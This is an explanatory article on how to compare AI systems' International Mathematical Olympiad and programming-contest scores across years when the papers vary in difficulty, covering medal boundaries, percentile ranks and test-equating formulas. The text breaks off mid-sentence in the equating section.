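# Adjusting AI competition results for papers that are harder in some years than in others

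## Why the same score can mean different things in different years

AI developers often report progress in mathematics by citing results in a competition written for people, usually the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. The problems are new each year, and they are harder in some years than in others, so comparing scores from different years requires adjusting for difficulty. There are several ways to do this, and they give different answers.

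The best-known AI results at the IMO were 28 points out of 42 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. A complete solution is worth seven points, so this looks like steady progress of one extra problem a year. But the lowest score that earned a human contestant gold was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. AI was therefore one point below the gold cutoff in 2024, level with it in 2025 and thirteen points above it in 2026, which looks like very little progress in the first year and a large gain in the second.

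Google DeepMind built the systems behind the 2024 and 2025 scores. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems in 2024, and that a version of the general-purpose model Gemini solved five in 2025. OpenAI also announced a score of 35 that year. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored the 42 by solving all six problems. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026).

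### The contest and its medals

Each country sends up to six students, who work alone. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, they attempt three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours a day and no calculators or books. They write out full proofs, and markers give each problem a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The six problems are that year's paper, the people who sit it are the field, and the points a contestant earns, before any adjustment for difficulty, are the raw score.

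Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so problems 1 and 4 are normally easy and problems 3 and 6 hard. Most high-school students could not solve even the easy problems at the IMO, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In 2024 most contestants solved problems 1 and 4, about a third got full marks on each of problems 2 and 5, and very few solved 3 or 6. Markers give partial credit sparingly, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point.

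The IMO's selection process makes it difficult to keep papers equally hard. Participating countries propose new problems, and a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist. The jury, made up of the national team leaders, sees the shortlist only on arrival and picks six problems. These must be kept secret from the contestants until the exam, so nobody can test them on a sample of students beforehand to measure how hard they are. The jury has to rely on its own judgement, and a "medium" problem one year can turn out much harder than a "medium" problem the next.

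The medal rule adjusts for the paper's difficulty for contestants. The jury awards medals to about half the field, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1:2:3. Roughly the top twelfth get gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze, though ties and jury votes push the actual shares up or down. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, traces the principle back to at least 1984. The jury sets the medal boundaries, the lowest raw scores that earn each medal, after the marking, when it knows how the field did, so a paper that everyone finds easy has high boundaries.

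A gold medal means a place near the top of one year's field rather than a fixed level of mathematics. This is fair to the students, who compete only against others who sat the same problems, but it makes medals hard to use for comparing successive AI systems over several years. Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" for this reason.

### How far the boundaries move

The figures up to 2025 come from the IMO's *Results* page, which lists average scores as a percentage of 42 (converted here to points). The 2026 boundaries come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and the medal count comes from Myers. The size of the field comes from *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026) by the MAA, which organises the American team.

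| Year | Contestants | Gold medals | Gold boundary | Silver boundary | Bronze boundary | Mean raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 616 | 49 | 31 | 24 | 15 | 15.5 |
| 2021 | 619 | 52 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 2022 | 589 | 44 | 34 | 29 | 23 | 20.3 |
| 2023 | 618 | 54 | 32 | 25 | 18 | 17.7 |
| 2024 | 609 | 58 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 16.0 |
| 2025 | 630 | 72 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 18.4 |
| 2026 | 666 | 55 | 29 | 23 | 16 | – |

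Between 2021 and 2022, the gold boundary rose by ten points and the mean score by almost nine. Contestants did not become that much better at mathematics in a year, so most of the change must have come from the difficulty of the papers. The 2021 contest was held remotely, which may account for a little of the gap. In 2024, an AI scored 28, the highest score that earned silver that year. The same score would have won gold in 2021 and only bronze in 2022.

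Individual contestants' scores also ranked differently from year to year. One member of the British team scored 35 in both 2024 and 2025. In 2024, according to the IMO, that score ranked fifth in the world. In 2025, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), it was the minimum score for gold, and 72 people scored at least that much. In 2026, a score of 35 ranked 17th. A score of 26 earned a bronze medal and 187th place in 2025, but a silver medal and 90th place in 2026.

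Another British student scored 28 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the same scores as Google's systems. The student may well have improved, but the seven extra points are poor evidence of it. They all came from problem 3, where the student went from 0 to 7 and the whole British team's total rose from 8 to 24.

The British results show where the papers differed. The table below gives the team's average on each problem, calculated from its members' marks in the 2025 and 2026 results and in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024), with the AI scores underneath. Six well-trained students don't represent the whole field, and the team's membership changed from year to year, so only large differences are informative.

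| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British team mean, 2024 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| British team mean, 2025 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| British team mean, 2026 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| RedNote, 2026 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

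The easy problems hardly matter to the comparison, since the British students solved nearly all of them every year. The 2025 paper had an unusually approachable problem 3 and a very hard problem 6. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports that 569 of the 630 contestants scored zero on problem 6 and six solved it completely, so the average score on it was between about 0.15 and 0.6 points out of seven. For a strong student, the 2025 paper was close to five solvable problems and one hopeless one, which largely explains why so many people finished on exactly 35. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* counted only one hard problem on the 2025 paper.

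In 2026 the difficulty came earlier, in problem 2. The British average on it was about half the average on problem 2 in 2025. A lower-ranked national team's total on problem 2 fell further, from 33 points out of 42 to 6. One of the two contestants who sat both years' papers for that team placed 243rd with 22 points in 2025 and 90th with 26 points in 2026.

How hard a paper is also depends on which contestants one looks at, so no single figure can capture it. The gold boundary was 35 in both 2005 and 2025. *International Mathematical Olympiad 2005 (Merida, Mexico) Scores* records a mean score of only 13.85, while the 2025 mean was 18.4. The 2005 paper was much harder for the average contestant but no harder at the gold boundary. It was arguably easier for the very best, since 16 people got full marks in 2005 and only five did in 2025.

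### One score, two unknowns

An AI system's raw score depends on both the system's ability and the paper's difficulty. The system and the paper both change every year, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a higher score came from a better system or an easier paper. Statisticians call the paper's difficulty a confound, meaning a factor that changes along with the one under study and affects the same outcome.

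A simple model makes the point exact. Suppose that a system's raw score $S$ in a given year equals its ability $A$ minus the paper's difficulty $D$, all in points. Then the change in score from one year to the next is

$$\Delta S = \Delta A - \Delta D.$$

From 2024 to 2025 the AI score rose by seven, so $\Delta A - \Delta D = 7$. This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit the scores. Ability could have risen by seven points with the papers equally hard, stayed the same with the 2025 paper seven points easier, or risen by ten points with the 2025 paper three points harder. Real scores don't follow this formula exactly, partly because they cannot go above 42, but a more realistic formula would have the same two unknowns.

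To compare the difficulty of two years' papers, it would help to have a solver whose ability stays fixed while the paper changes. The 2024 system would be such a solver if it were run on the 2025 paper under unchanged conditions. With $\Delta A = 0$, any change in its score would be due to the paper. Scores from more AI systems on the 2025 paper would show which system was best that year, but not how the paper compared with the one before. Running a newer system on an older paper is easier to arrange, but the newer system's training data may include the solutions.

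Several hundred people sit each paper, so their scores can be used to estimate how its difficulty changed. If the human field was equally good in 2024 and 2025, the 2.3-point rise in its mean score implies that the 2025 paper was 2.3 points easier. Subtracting this from the AI's seven-point gain leaves a real gain of 4.7 points. However, the correction depends on which human measure is used. The gold boundary rose by six points, which would leave a gain of one, while the bronze boundary rose by three, which would leave a gain of four.

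The 2025 paper was easier by different amounts for contestants at different levels, so the right adjustment depends on which contestants, if any, the AI system most resembles. The 2024 results give some reason to doubt that AI systems resemble any of them. Google's systems solved problem 6, on which the whole British team scored six points out of 42, but failed on problem 5, on which the team scored 31.

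The direction of the correction is clearer for 2025 to 2026. The raw AI score rose by seven points again, while the gold, silver and bronze boundaries fell by six, five and three points. Adjusting for any of these drops gives a larger improvement, between ten and thirteen points. The true improvement may be even larger, because the 2026 score was perfect and could not have been higher.

### What else changed between the years

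The three results came from papers of different difficulty, taken under different conditions. Adjusting for difficulty cannot correct for the difference in conditions.

The most obvious difference between years is how much time the AI systems had. In 2024 Google's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while the students had four and a half hours for each set of three. In 2025 Gemini worked within the students' time limit. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the 2026 AI entrants received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline.

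Epoch AI did not consider the extra days in 2024 particularly relevant, because engineers can usually make a working method faster later, and it was more interested in whether a system could solve the problem at all. That reasoning is sensible if the aim is to find out what AI can do, but less convincing if the claim is that a system performed at the level of a medallist, since a medallist would also do better with three days.

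A time limit does not fix the amount of computation either. In 2025, Gemini used what Google calls parallel thinking, in which the model explores many possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. Running these attempts in parallel can fit far more than four and a half hours of work into a four-and-a-half-hour limit, so we can't use the limit alone to compare the computing power behind the three scores.

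The task also changed form. The 2024 systems worked in formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step of a proof, and human experts first had to translate the problems by hand. In 2025, Gemini read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary English. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the 2025 result "much more impressive" because a single model had achieved it within the time limit and without manual translation.

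Willison's point and the boundary figures support opposite corrections to the seven-point rise. The rise overstates the improvement if the 2025 paper was easier, but understates it if the 2025 conditions were stricter. The scores don't show which effect is larger. Nor does moving from one point short of gold to level with it mean that Google made one point's worth of progress.

The marking has also differed between entries. Google's 2025 entry was among the first AI results that the IMO's own markers graded, using the same criteria as for students, so the 2024 score did not have that check. OpenAI did not enter the 2025 competition and tested its model on the problems itself, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). RedNote said that it submitted its 2026 solutions to the organisers and that the rules forbade human intervention during the test. The IMO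 confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but it did not review the system or the process that produced them.

Finally, the three scores come from more than one system and more than one company. They are the best results that developers chose to announce, and developers can withhold poor ones. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI noted that Google might publish AlphaProof's score only if it was impressive. The 2026 result, however, does not look like a lucky exception. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave that year's problems to four other leading models and reported that all of them scored 42, though these were private runs without official grading.

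### Four positions

To separate ability from difficulty one needs information from outside the AI scores, and there are four main views about where to get it.

The first approach is to compare the system only with the people who sat the same paper and report its rank among them instead of its points.

A second approach is to use the distributions of human scores to convert scores on one year's paper into equivalent scores on another's. Exam boards use this procedure and call it equating.

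The third position is to fit a statistical model that places every problem and every solver, human or machine, on a common scale of difficulty and ability.

Position four is to set the totals aside and examine the individual problems, asking what each one demanded and how the system solved it.

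## Position one: compare the system with the people who sat the same paper

The simplest way to deal with a paper's difficulty is to avoid having to estimate it. If an AI system and several hundred people attempt the same problems, a hard paper lowers everyone's score and leaves the system's place among them unchanged. In the model above, the system scores $A - D$ and a contestant of ability $A_i$ scores $A_i - D$. The system does better than the contestant if

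$$A - D > A_i - D,$$

which is the same as $A > A_i$. The difficulty cancels, so nobody needs to know what it was.

The argument holds even when a single number $D$ can't describe how a paper's difficulty affects scores. For example, a hard paper might bunch most contestants near zero and spread out only the best. Apart from ties, the order of the contestants stays the same as long as greater ability never leads to a lower score. But the argument does require the paper to be equally hard for people and machines, and some problems suit machines better.

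Medals are also easy to understand. Most people know roughly what a gold medal means, but few could say whether a score of 35 out of 42 is impressive.

### Medals and placements in programming contests

Developers rely on this argument whenever they announce a medal, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI did after the 2025 IMO. In programming contests they have often announced a placement as well.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO and is also for school students. Contestants write programs to solve six problems worth up to 100 points each, and a program that handles only the easier cases earns some of the points. The medal proportions are the same as at the IMO. In 2025, 28 of the 330 contestants won gold, each scoring at least 438.30 points. An OpenAI system took part online under the same time limit and cap of 50 submissions per problem as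 the contestants. It came sixth, behind five human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

In 2026 the gold boundary was 361.12, a score that would have earned silver the year before. IOI raw scores are therefore no easier to compare across years than IMO scores, and a system's rank among that year's contestants is more informative. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built by the chipmaker Nvidia scored 535.4. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Nvidia ran its system during the contest, before the problems were public and under the contestants' limits on time, internet access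 and submissions, but the system was not an official entrant and the IOI did not supervise the run.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three with one computer per team. A team gets credit for a problem only if its program passes every test. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, and time breaks ties, with 20 minutes added for each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solves. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reported that Google's model solved 10 of the 12 problems in the 2025 finals. It would have come second among the 139 teams.

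OpenAI's system did better still, solving all 12 problems while the best human team solved 11, according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad that Willison quoted. The system needed nine submissions for the hardest problem, which would have added 160 minutes to its time, but this would not have changed its rank because no team solved as many problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reported that the score would have been enough for first place. There is no newer result to compare because the ICPC has scheduled its 2026 finals for April 2027.

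Gold is a much stricter standard at the ICPC than at the olympiads. Only the top four teams get it, which in 2025 was 2.9% of the field, compared with a nominal twelfth (8.3%) at the IMO and IOI. The chemistry olympiad's rules reserve gold for the top 10–12% of contestants, and IChO's *Protocol on the Final Results* (2026) gives that year's share as 11.29%. A system with gold medals in several subjects has not necessarily reached the same standard in each.

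### Percentile rank

A percentile rank avoids this problem by giving the system's position directly. If $N$ people sat the paper, $B$ of them scored below the system and $T$ scored the same, its percentile rank is

$$PR = 100 \times \frac{B + T/2}{N}.$$

Counting half of the tied contestants places the system in the middle of the group that it tied with.

At the 2025 IMO, 630 people competed. The IMO ranks a score of 35 as 27th, so 26 people did better. As 72 people won gold and 35 was the lowest gold score, 46 must have scored exactly 35. That leaves 558 below, and the percentile rank of the Google and OpenAI systems was

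$$100 \times \frac{558 + 23}{630} \approx 92.2.$$

How ties are counted matters here because so many contestants tied. The IMO's website shows 95.9% for the same score because it counts everyone who tied. Counting none of them would give 88.6%. A company could truthfully say that only 4.1% of contestants beat its system, while a critic could point out that 11.4% did at least as well.

For Google's score of 28 in 2024, the calculation is less exact. There were 609 contestants, and the 58 gold medallists all scored higher, so 551 scored 28 or less. If $T$ of them scored exactly 28, the percentile rank is

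$$100 \times \frac{551 - T/2}{609}.$$

At least one contestant, the British student mentioned earlier, scored 28, so the percentile rank cannot be above 90.4. The number of silver medals gives a lower limit. There were 123, and the medal counts that Myers gives for alternative boundaries imply that 35 of these went to people who scored exactly 22, the lowest silver score. At most 88 people can therefore have scored 28, and if all of them did, the percentile rank would be 83.3. The true value is probably nearer the top of this range, since those 88 people could each have had any of six scores.

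The same 28 points would have ranked much lower in 2025. That year 147 people scored more and 29 scored exactly 28, giving a percentile rank of 74.4.

The table gives the main AI results in this form. For the 2026 IMO it uses InternetUA's count of seven perfect human scores, and for the 2026 IOI it uses the field of 375 that Zhong reports in *IOI 2026*. The ICPC percentile ranks compare the systems with teams.

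| Contest | System | Raw score | Ahead of the system | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | Google DeepMind | 28 of 42 | 58 of 609 | 83.3–90.4 |
| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 35 of 42 | 26 of 630 | 92.2 |
| IMO 2026 | RedNote | 42 of 42 | 0 of 666 | 99.5 |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | – | 5 of 330 | 98.5 |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 | 0 of 375 | 100 |
| ICPC 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 | 1 of 139 | 99.3 |
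| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 | 0 of 139 | 100 |

### How steady is the medal line?

If a medal is used as a proxy for rank, its boundary should fall at about the same place in the ranking every year. The IMO jury decides where the boundaries fall, within rules that allow some variation. The 1:2:3 ratio of gold to silver to bronze medals is only approximate, and the jury can give medals to more than half the contestants if two-thirds of its members agree.

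According to Myers, since 2015 the jurors have voted on figures and bar charts that show how many medals each option would produce. They do not see the corresponding scores, which makes it harder to favour their own students, but they still argue for a long time. Despite the two-thirds requirement, which also dates from 2015, the number of medals exceeded half the number of contestants in five of the seven contests from 2020 to 2026.

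Myers thinks a consistent rule would be fairer, and tested several against juries' actual decisions from 1986 to 2026. A rule of never giving medals to more than half the field would have mispredicted the number of medals in 17 of the 41 years. A rule of getting as close to half as possible, above or below, would have been wrong in only nine. Juries evidently care more about coming close to half than about staying under it.

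For gold and silver, Myers compared seven rules. One of them makes the number of golds as close as possible to a sixth of all medals. Myers prefers a rule that looks at the three medals together. With $g$ golds, $s$ silvers and $b$ bronzes, it picks the boundaries that minimise

$$\frac{2g}{s} + \frac{s}{2g} + \frac{3g}{b} + \frac{b}{3g} + \frac{3s}{2b} + \frac{2b}{3s}.$$

The terms form three pairs, each a ratio and its inverse. A pair adds up to 2 if the two medals are in the right proportion and more otherwise, so the lowest possible total is 6.

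Any such rule is hard to apply exactly because contestants with the same score must get the same medal. In 2025 a twelfth of the field would have been 52 or 53 people, but 26 had scored more than 35 and 46 had scored exactly 35. The jury could therefore give 26 golds or 72, but no number in between. It chose 72, or 11.4% of the field, the largest share since 1981. All seven rules would also have given 72. The actual medals come to 6.27 on Myers's preferred measure, whereas raising the gold boundary to 36 and leaving the others unchanged would have given 7.82.

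Such a large cluster at the gold boundary was unusual. According to a blog post quoted in a Hacker News thread started by ilreb, 35 was the most common score in 2025, and before that the most common score had last been high enough for gold in 1994. There was no such cluster in 2026, when 55 of the 666 contestants won gold. That is 8.3%, almost exactly a twelfth.

The number of golds depends on the jury's choice of cutoff as well as on ties. In 2020, four of Myers's seven rules would have given 58 golds, but the committee standing in for the jury at that year's remote contest gave 49. In 2024 the jury gave 58, while three of the rules would have given 46, which would have left Google's system at least two points short of gold instead of one. Since 2015 the share of contestants with gold has ranged from 6.8% to 11.4%.

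The gold boundary looks steadier if ties are split. The lowest gold score in 2024 was 29, which twelve people got, and its percentile rank was 91.5. The lowest gold score in 2025 had a percentile rank of 92.2. The boundary was in nearly the same place in both years, even though the share of golds rose from 9.5% to 11.4%. This is good evidence for the first position, at least for those two years. But a medal is all or nothing, and both of Google's scores were right next to the boundary.

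If the 2025 boundary had been 36, both companies would have had to announce silver for the same solutions and the same percentile rank of 92.2. If it had been 34, they would still have announced gold. If the 2024 boundary had been one point lower, AI would have first reached gold that year. With that change and a 2025 boundary of 36, Google's result would have fallen from gold to silver while its raw score rose by seven points.

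Neither change was likely, given how the scores were distributed, but the 2025 gold boundary was not far from being 36 instead of 35. Suppose ten of the silver medallists had scored 35. A boundary of 35 would then have produced 82 golds, and a boundary of 36 would have produced 26. The target, one-sixth of all medals, was 53.5. Because 26 is slightly closer to that than 82, the simplest of Myers's rules would have set the boundary at 36, while Myers's preferred rule would have kept it at 35. Whether the AI systems, which scored 35, had reached "gold-medal level" could therefore have depended on the marks of ten contestants and on which rule the jury chose.

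### What a rank can and cannot establish

A rank shows how a system compared with a particular group of people on a particular set of problems, and it does this better than a raw score or a medal. It also helps prevent exaggeration. After the 2025 IMO, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested that the result, 35 points, might come to look like a moon landing. Ernest Davis and Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, replied that a tie for 27th place in a contest for school students was nothing like one, though they were impressed by the mathematics.

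How fair the comparison is depends on the conditions under which the system was tested. Davis and Marcus quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned against ranking AI systems alongside contestants, or one another, when the companies choose their own test method. Nvidia's system kept to the official IOI limits, yet it used up to 760 high-end processors at once and generated as many as 1,800 candidate programs per problem to choose the 50 it could submit. Ficek and colleagues themselves say that this was not an equal-resource comparison. The system finished ahead of every contestant under the contest's limits, which is a real achievement, but this does not show that it is a better programmer than the winner.

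Ranks are less reliable as a measure of progress, but a large rise is still evidence of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system went from the 49th percentile at the IOI in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. It is hard to see how that could have happened without a much better system, because the people who compete change from year to year, but not by enough to turn an average contestant into one of the top six.

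Percentile ranks are less reliable for measuring smaller changes. Google's percentile rank at the IMO rose from somewhere between 83.3 and 90.4 in 2024 to 92.2 in 2025. If the 2024 figure was near the top of that range, the improvement was about two percentage points, or roughly a dozen places in a field of 630. A single mark on the 2025 paper made a bigger difference than that. With 34 points instead of 35, the system's percentile rank would have been at most 88.6. One more mark, such as the partial credit that 45 contestants got on problem 6, would have raised it to at least 95.9.

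The Nvidia results raise a deeper doubt, because the system's lead over the gold boundary grew mostly through a fall in the boundary. Ficek and colleagues ran their general method five times on each of two IOI papers. On the 2025 paper it averaged 502.0 points, above the gold boundary but below the best contestant's score, since they say no AI had outscored the top human on any IOI paper before their 2026 run. On the 2026 paper it averaged 521.7, more than any contestant scored. Its score rose by only 20 points while the boundary fell by 77, so its lead grew from 64 points to 161.

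One explanation is that the system had improved a lot and the harder paper hid most of the improvement. Nvidia did retrain its model for the 2026 contest, which may be part of the answer. Another is that the 2026 problems were harder for people but not for the machine. In that case, comparing the system with people doesn't cancel out the difficulty, and the system gained places without becoming much better. The rank is the same under both explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them. First place wasn't assured on the 2026 paper either, because the lowest of the five runs scored 495.0, about three points less than Xu.

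Once a system beats every contestant, a higher score can't raise its percentile rank. Nvidia's score of 535.4 gives a percentile rank of 100, and so would 499 or a perfect 600. At the IMO, the highest possible rank is slightly below 100 because some contestants also get full marks. A perfect score of 42 had a percentile rank of 99.6 in 2025, when five contestants achieved it, and 99.5 in 2026, when seven did, so an AI that solved every problem in both years would appear to have got slightly worse.

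## Position two: convert scores between years, as exam boards do

Exam boards often have to compare people who sat different papers. A university entrance test may run several times a year with new questions each time, because candidates would otherwise share the old ones with later candidates. Some papers turn out harder than others, but universities need a score to mean the same thing whichever sitting it came from. Boards therefore equate the papers, which means working out which score on one paper corresponds to each score on another, and then report everyone's results on a single scale.

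Equating uses the same human results as a percentile rank but gives its answer in points, so it can show how large an improvement was. For the IMO, it converts the 35 points that AI scored in 2025 into about 29.4 points on the 2024 paper. Google's systems scored 28 on that paper, so the seven-point rise shrinks to between one and two points. The conversion assumes that the contestants of 2024 and 2025 were equally good, which is much harder to check than the arithmetic.

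### Separating the paper from the people

If this year's candidates average more points than last year's, either the paper was easier or the candidates were better. Exam boards have three main ways of finding out which.

In a single-group design, the same people sit both papers, so any difference between their two average scores must come from the papers rather than from the people's ability. This assumes that sitting the first paper doesn't affect how people do on the second. But people get tired, or learn something useful from the first paper, so boards usually give half the group the papers in the opposite order.

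The IMO's closest equivalent is students who compete more than once, such as the two British students whose 2024 and 2025 scores are compared in the opening section. But they had a year of training between the two papers, and any improvement makes the later paper look easier than it was.

In an equivalent-groups design, two groups of equal ability each sit a different paper. A board can arrange this by handing out the two papers at random in the same exam hall. The groups then differ only by chance, and those differences are small when thousands of people take part. Without randomisation, a board can only assume that two years' candidates are equally able, as must anyone equating IMO papers.

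When the groups do differ, boards usually add an anchor, a set of questions that both groups answer. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, describe this and the equivalent-groups design as the two common approaches in large-scale testing. Suppose that group $P$ sits paper $X$, group $Q$ sits paper $Y$, and both answer the anchor $V$, with all scores on the same scale. If an average score equals ability minus difficulty, as in the simple model used earlier, then

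$$\bar X = A_P - D_X, \qquad \bar Y = A_Q - D_Y, \qquad \bar V_Q - \bar V_P = A_Q - A_P.$$

The anchor's own difficulty has dropped out of the last equation because it was the same for both groups. Combining the three gives the difference in difficulty between the papers:

$$D_X - D_Y = (\bar Y - \bar X) - (\bar V_Q - \bar V_P).$$

For example, if this year's candidates score five points higher on average than last year's, but three points higher on the repeated questions, the new paper was only two points easier.

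This works only if the repeated questions are as hard the second time as they were the first, which they won't be if candidates have seen them. *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to a piece of equating software, points out that the anchor also has to capture the whole difference in ability between the groups. An anchor of only algebra questions would not show that one group was better at geometry.

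The IMO has no anchor problems. Each year's problems become public after the exam, so the jury can't secretly reuse them. The scores alone therefore can't show whether the two years' contestants were equally able.

### Three conversion formulas

Once the groups are comparable, or someone decides to treat them as comparable, the remaining task is to find the score $e(x)$ on the old paper $Y$ that corresponds to a score $x$ on the new paper $X$. Let $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ be the average scores on the two papers, and $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ the standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread around the average.

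Mean equating assumes that one paper is harder than the other by the same number of points for everyone. Equivalent scores then lie the same distance from their averages, so $e(x) - \mu_Y = x - \mu_X$, and

$$e(x) = x - \mu_X + \mu_Y.$$

Taking 2.3 points off the 2025 score because the field's average had risen by that much, as in the opening section, was mean equating.

Linear equating also allows for a difference in spread. It treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from their averages:

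$$\frac{e(x) - \mu_Y}{\sigma_Y} = \frac{x - \mu_X}{\sigma_X}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x - \mu_X).$$

The IMO papers of 2017 and 2020 show how much this can matter. The average scores were similar, at 14.6 and 15.5, but the standard deviations were 6.9 and 10.5. Contestants bunched together in 2017, and 25 points were enough for gold. Mean equating converts that 25 into 25.9 on the 2020 paper, which is well short of the 31 needed for gold that year. Linear equating gives

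$$15.519 + \frac{10.488}{6.885}(25 - 14.582) \approx 31.4,$$

which is almost exactly the gold boundary.

However, linear equating can produce impossible scores. The highest score in 2017 was 35, which three contestants got. The same formula converts it to 46.6 points out of 42.

Equipercentile equating avoids this by matching ranks. Let $F(x)$ be the share of people scoring at or below $x$ on the new paper and $G(y)$ the share at or below $y$ on the old one. Two scores are equivalent if they cut off the same share of the field, so $G(e(x)) = F(x)$ and

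$$e(x) = G^{-1}(F(x)).$$

Whole-number scores cause a small difficulty, because there is rarely a score on the old paper with exactly the right share below it. The usual solution is to spread the people on each score evenly over an interval one point wide, so that those on 29 fill the range from 28.5 to 29.5. Suppose that a score on the new paper has percentile rank $p$, written as a fraction, and $N$ people sat the old paper. Counting up from the bottom, the person in position $Np$ has some score $y$. If $B$ people scored below $y$ and $T$ people scored exactly $y$, the converted score is

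$$e(x) = y - 0.5 + \frac{Np - B}{T}.$$

This converts the top score of 35 in 2017 to 40 in 2020, which a contestant could actually get.

Linear and equipercentile equating are routine. Livingston (2004) covers both in *Equating Test Scores (Without IRT)*, a half-day class for new statistical staff at Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation. More elaborate versions smooth irregularities in the data. Vařejková and colleagues spread each score with a smooth curve instead of a flat interval, and their general method includes all three formulas as special cases.

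### Google's 2025 score on the 2024 paper

We can convert the AI score of 35 in 2025 to the 2024 paper. Its percentile rank, worked out in the previous section, was 92.2, or $581/630$ as a fraction. The 2024 field had 609 contestants, and $609 \times 581/630$ is 561.6, so we need the 2024 score with 561.6 contestants below it.

The IMO's individual rankings are enough to find it. An American student who scored 29 in 2024 came 47th according to the IMO, so 46 people did better. A British student who scored 28 came 59th, so 58 people scored 29 or more and 12 of them scored exactly 29. That leaves 551 people on 28 or less. To reach 561.6 we have to count 10.6 of the 12 people on 29, which gives

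$$e(35) = 28.5 + \frac{561.6 - 551}{12} \approx 29.4.$$

On the 2024 paper's scale, AI therefore improved from 28 to 29.4.

Mean equating gives a very different answer, 32.7, a gain of 4.7 points, as found in the opening section. The table applies both methods to the three medal boundaries of 2025, using tie counts from the IMO's rankings and from Myers's medal counts.

| Score in 2025 | Contestants above | Contestants tied | Percentile rank | Mean equating to 2024 | Equipercentile equating to 2024 |
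|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (gold) | 26 | 46 | 92.2 | 32.7 | 29.4 |
| 28 (silver) | 147 | 29 | 74.4 | 25.7 | 22.2 |
| 19 (bronze) | 302 | 19 | 50.6 | 16.7 | 16.1 |

The methods nearly agree for a contestant in the middle of the field but differ by more than three points for one near the top. That gap is large, since Vařejková and colleagues treat half a point as the smallest difference between two conversions that matters in practice. The equipercentile figure is the better guide here because the average depends mostly on contestants who scored far below the AI systems, and the 2025 paper was only about three points easier for contestants in the middle.

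The equipercentile results are also close to the 2024 medal boundaries of 29, 22 and 16. The medal rule gives roughly the same share of contestants each medal every year, so comparing medal boundaries is a crude form of equipercentile equating and doesn't independently confirm the results.

We can also convert Google's 2024 score of 28 to the 2025 paper. An American student who scored 27 in 2024 came 76th, so 17 people must have scored 28. This puts the percentile rank of Google's score at 89.1, whereas the previous section could only place it between 83.3 and 90.4. The equivalent score on the 2025 paper is 34.6. Measured on that paper, AI improved by 0.4 points instead of 1.4, or by zero if we round to whole marks.

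Both figures are correct. Points were worth different amounts on the two papers, because 46 people shared a score of 35 in 2025 and only 12 shared a score of 29 in 2024. Those 46 people took places 27 to 72, or roughly places 26 to 70 when scaled to the size of the 2024 field. Contestants in those places in 2024 scored from 28 to 30 or 31 points. A score of 35 in 2025 could therefore be about as good as Google's 28 in 2024, or equivalent to two or three points more on the 2024 paper.

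Luck in who happened to compete adds further uncertainty. If we treat each field as a random sample from a larger pool of possible contestants, the standard error of the converted score is roughly

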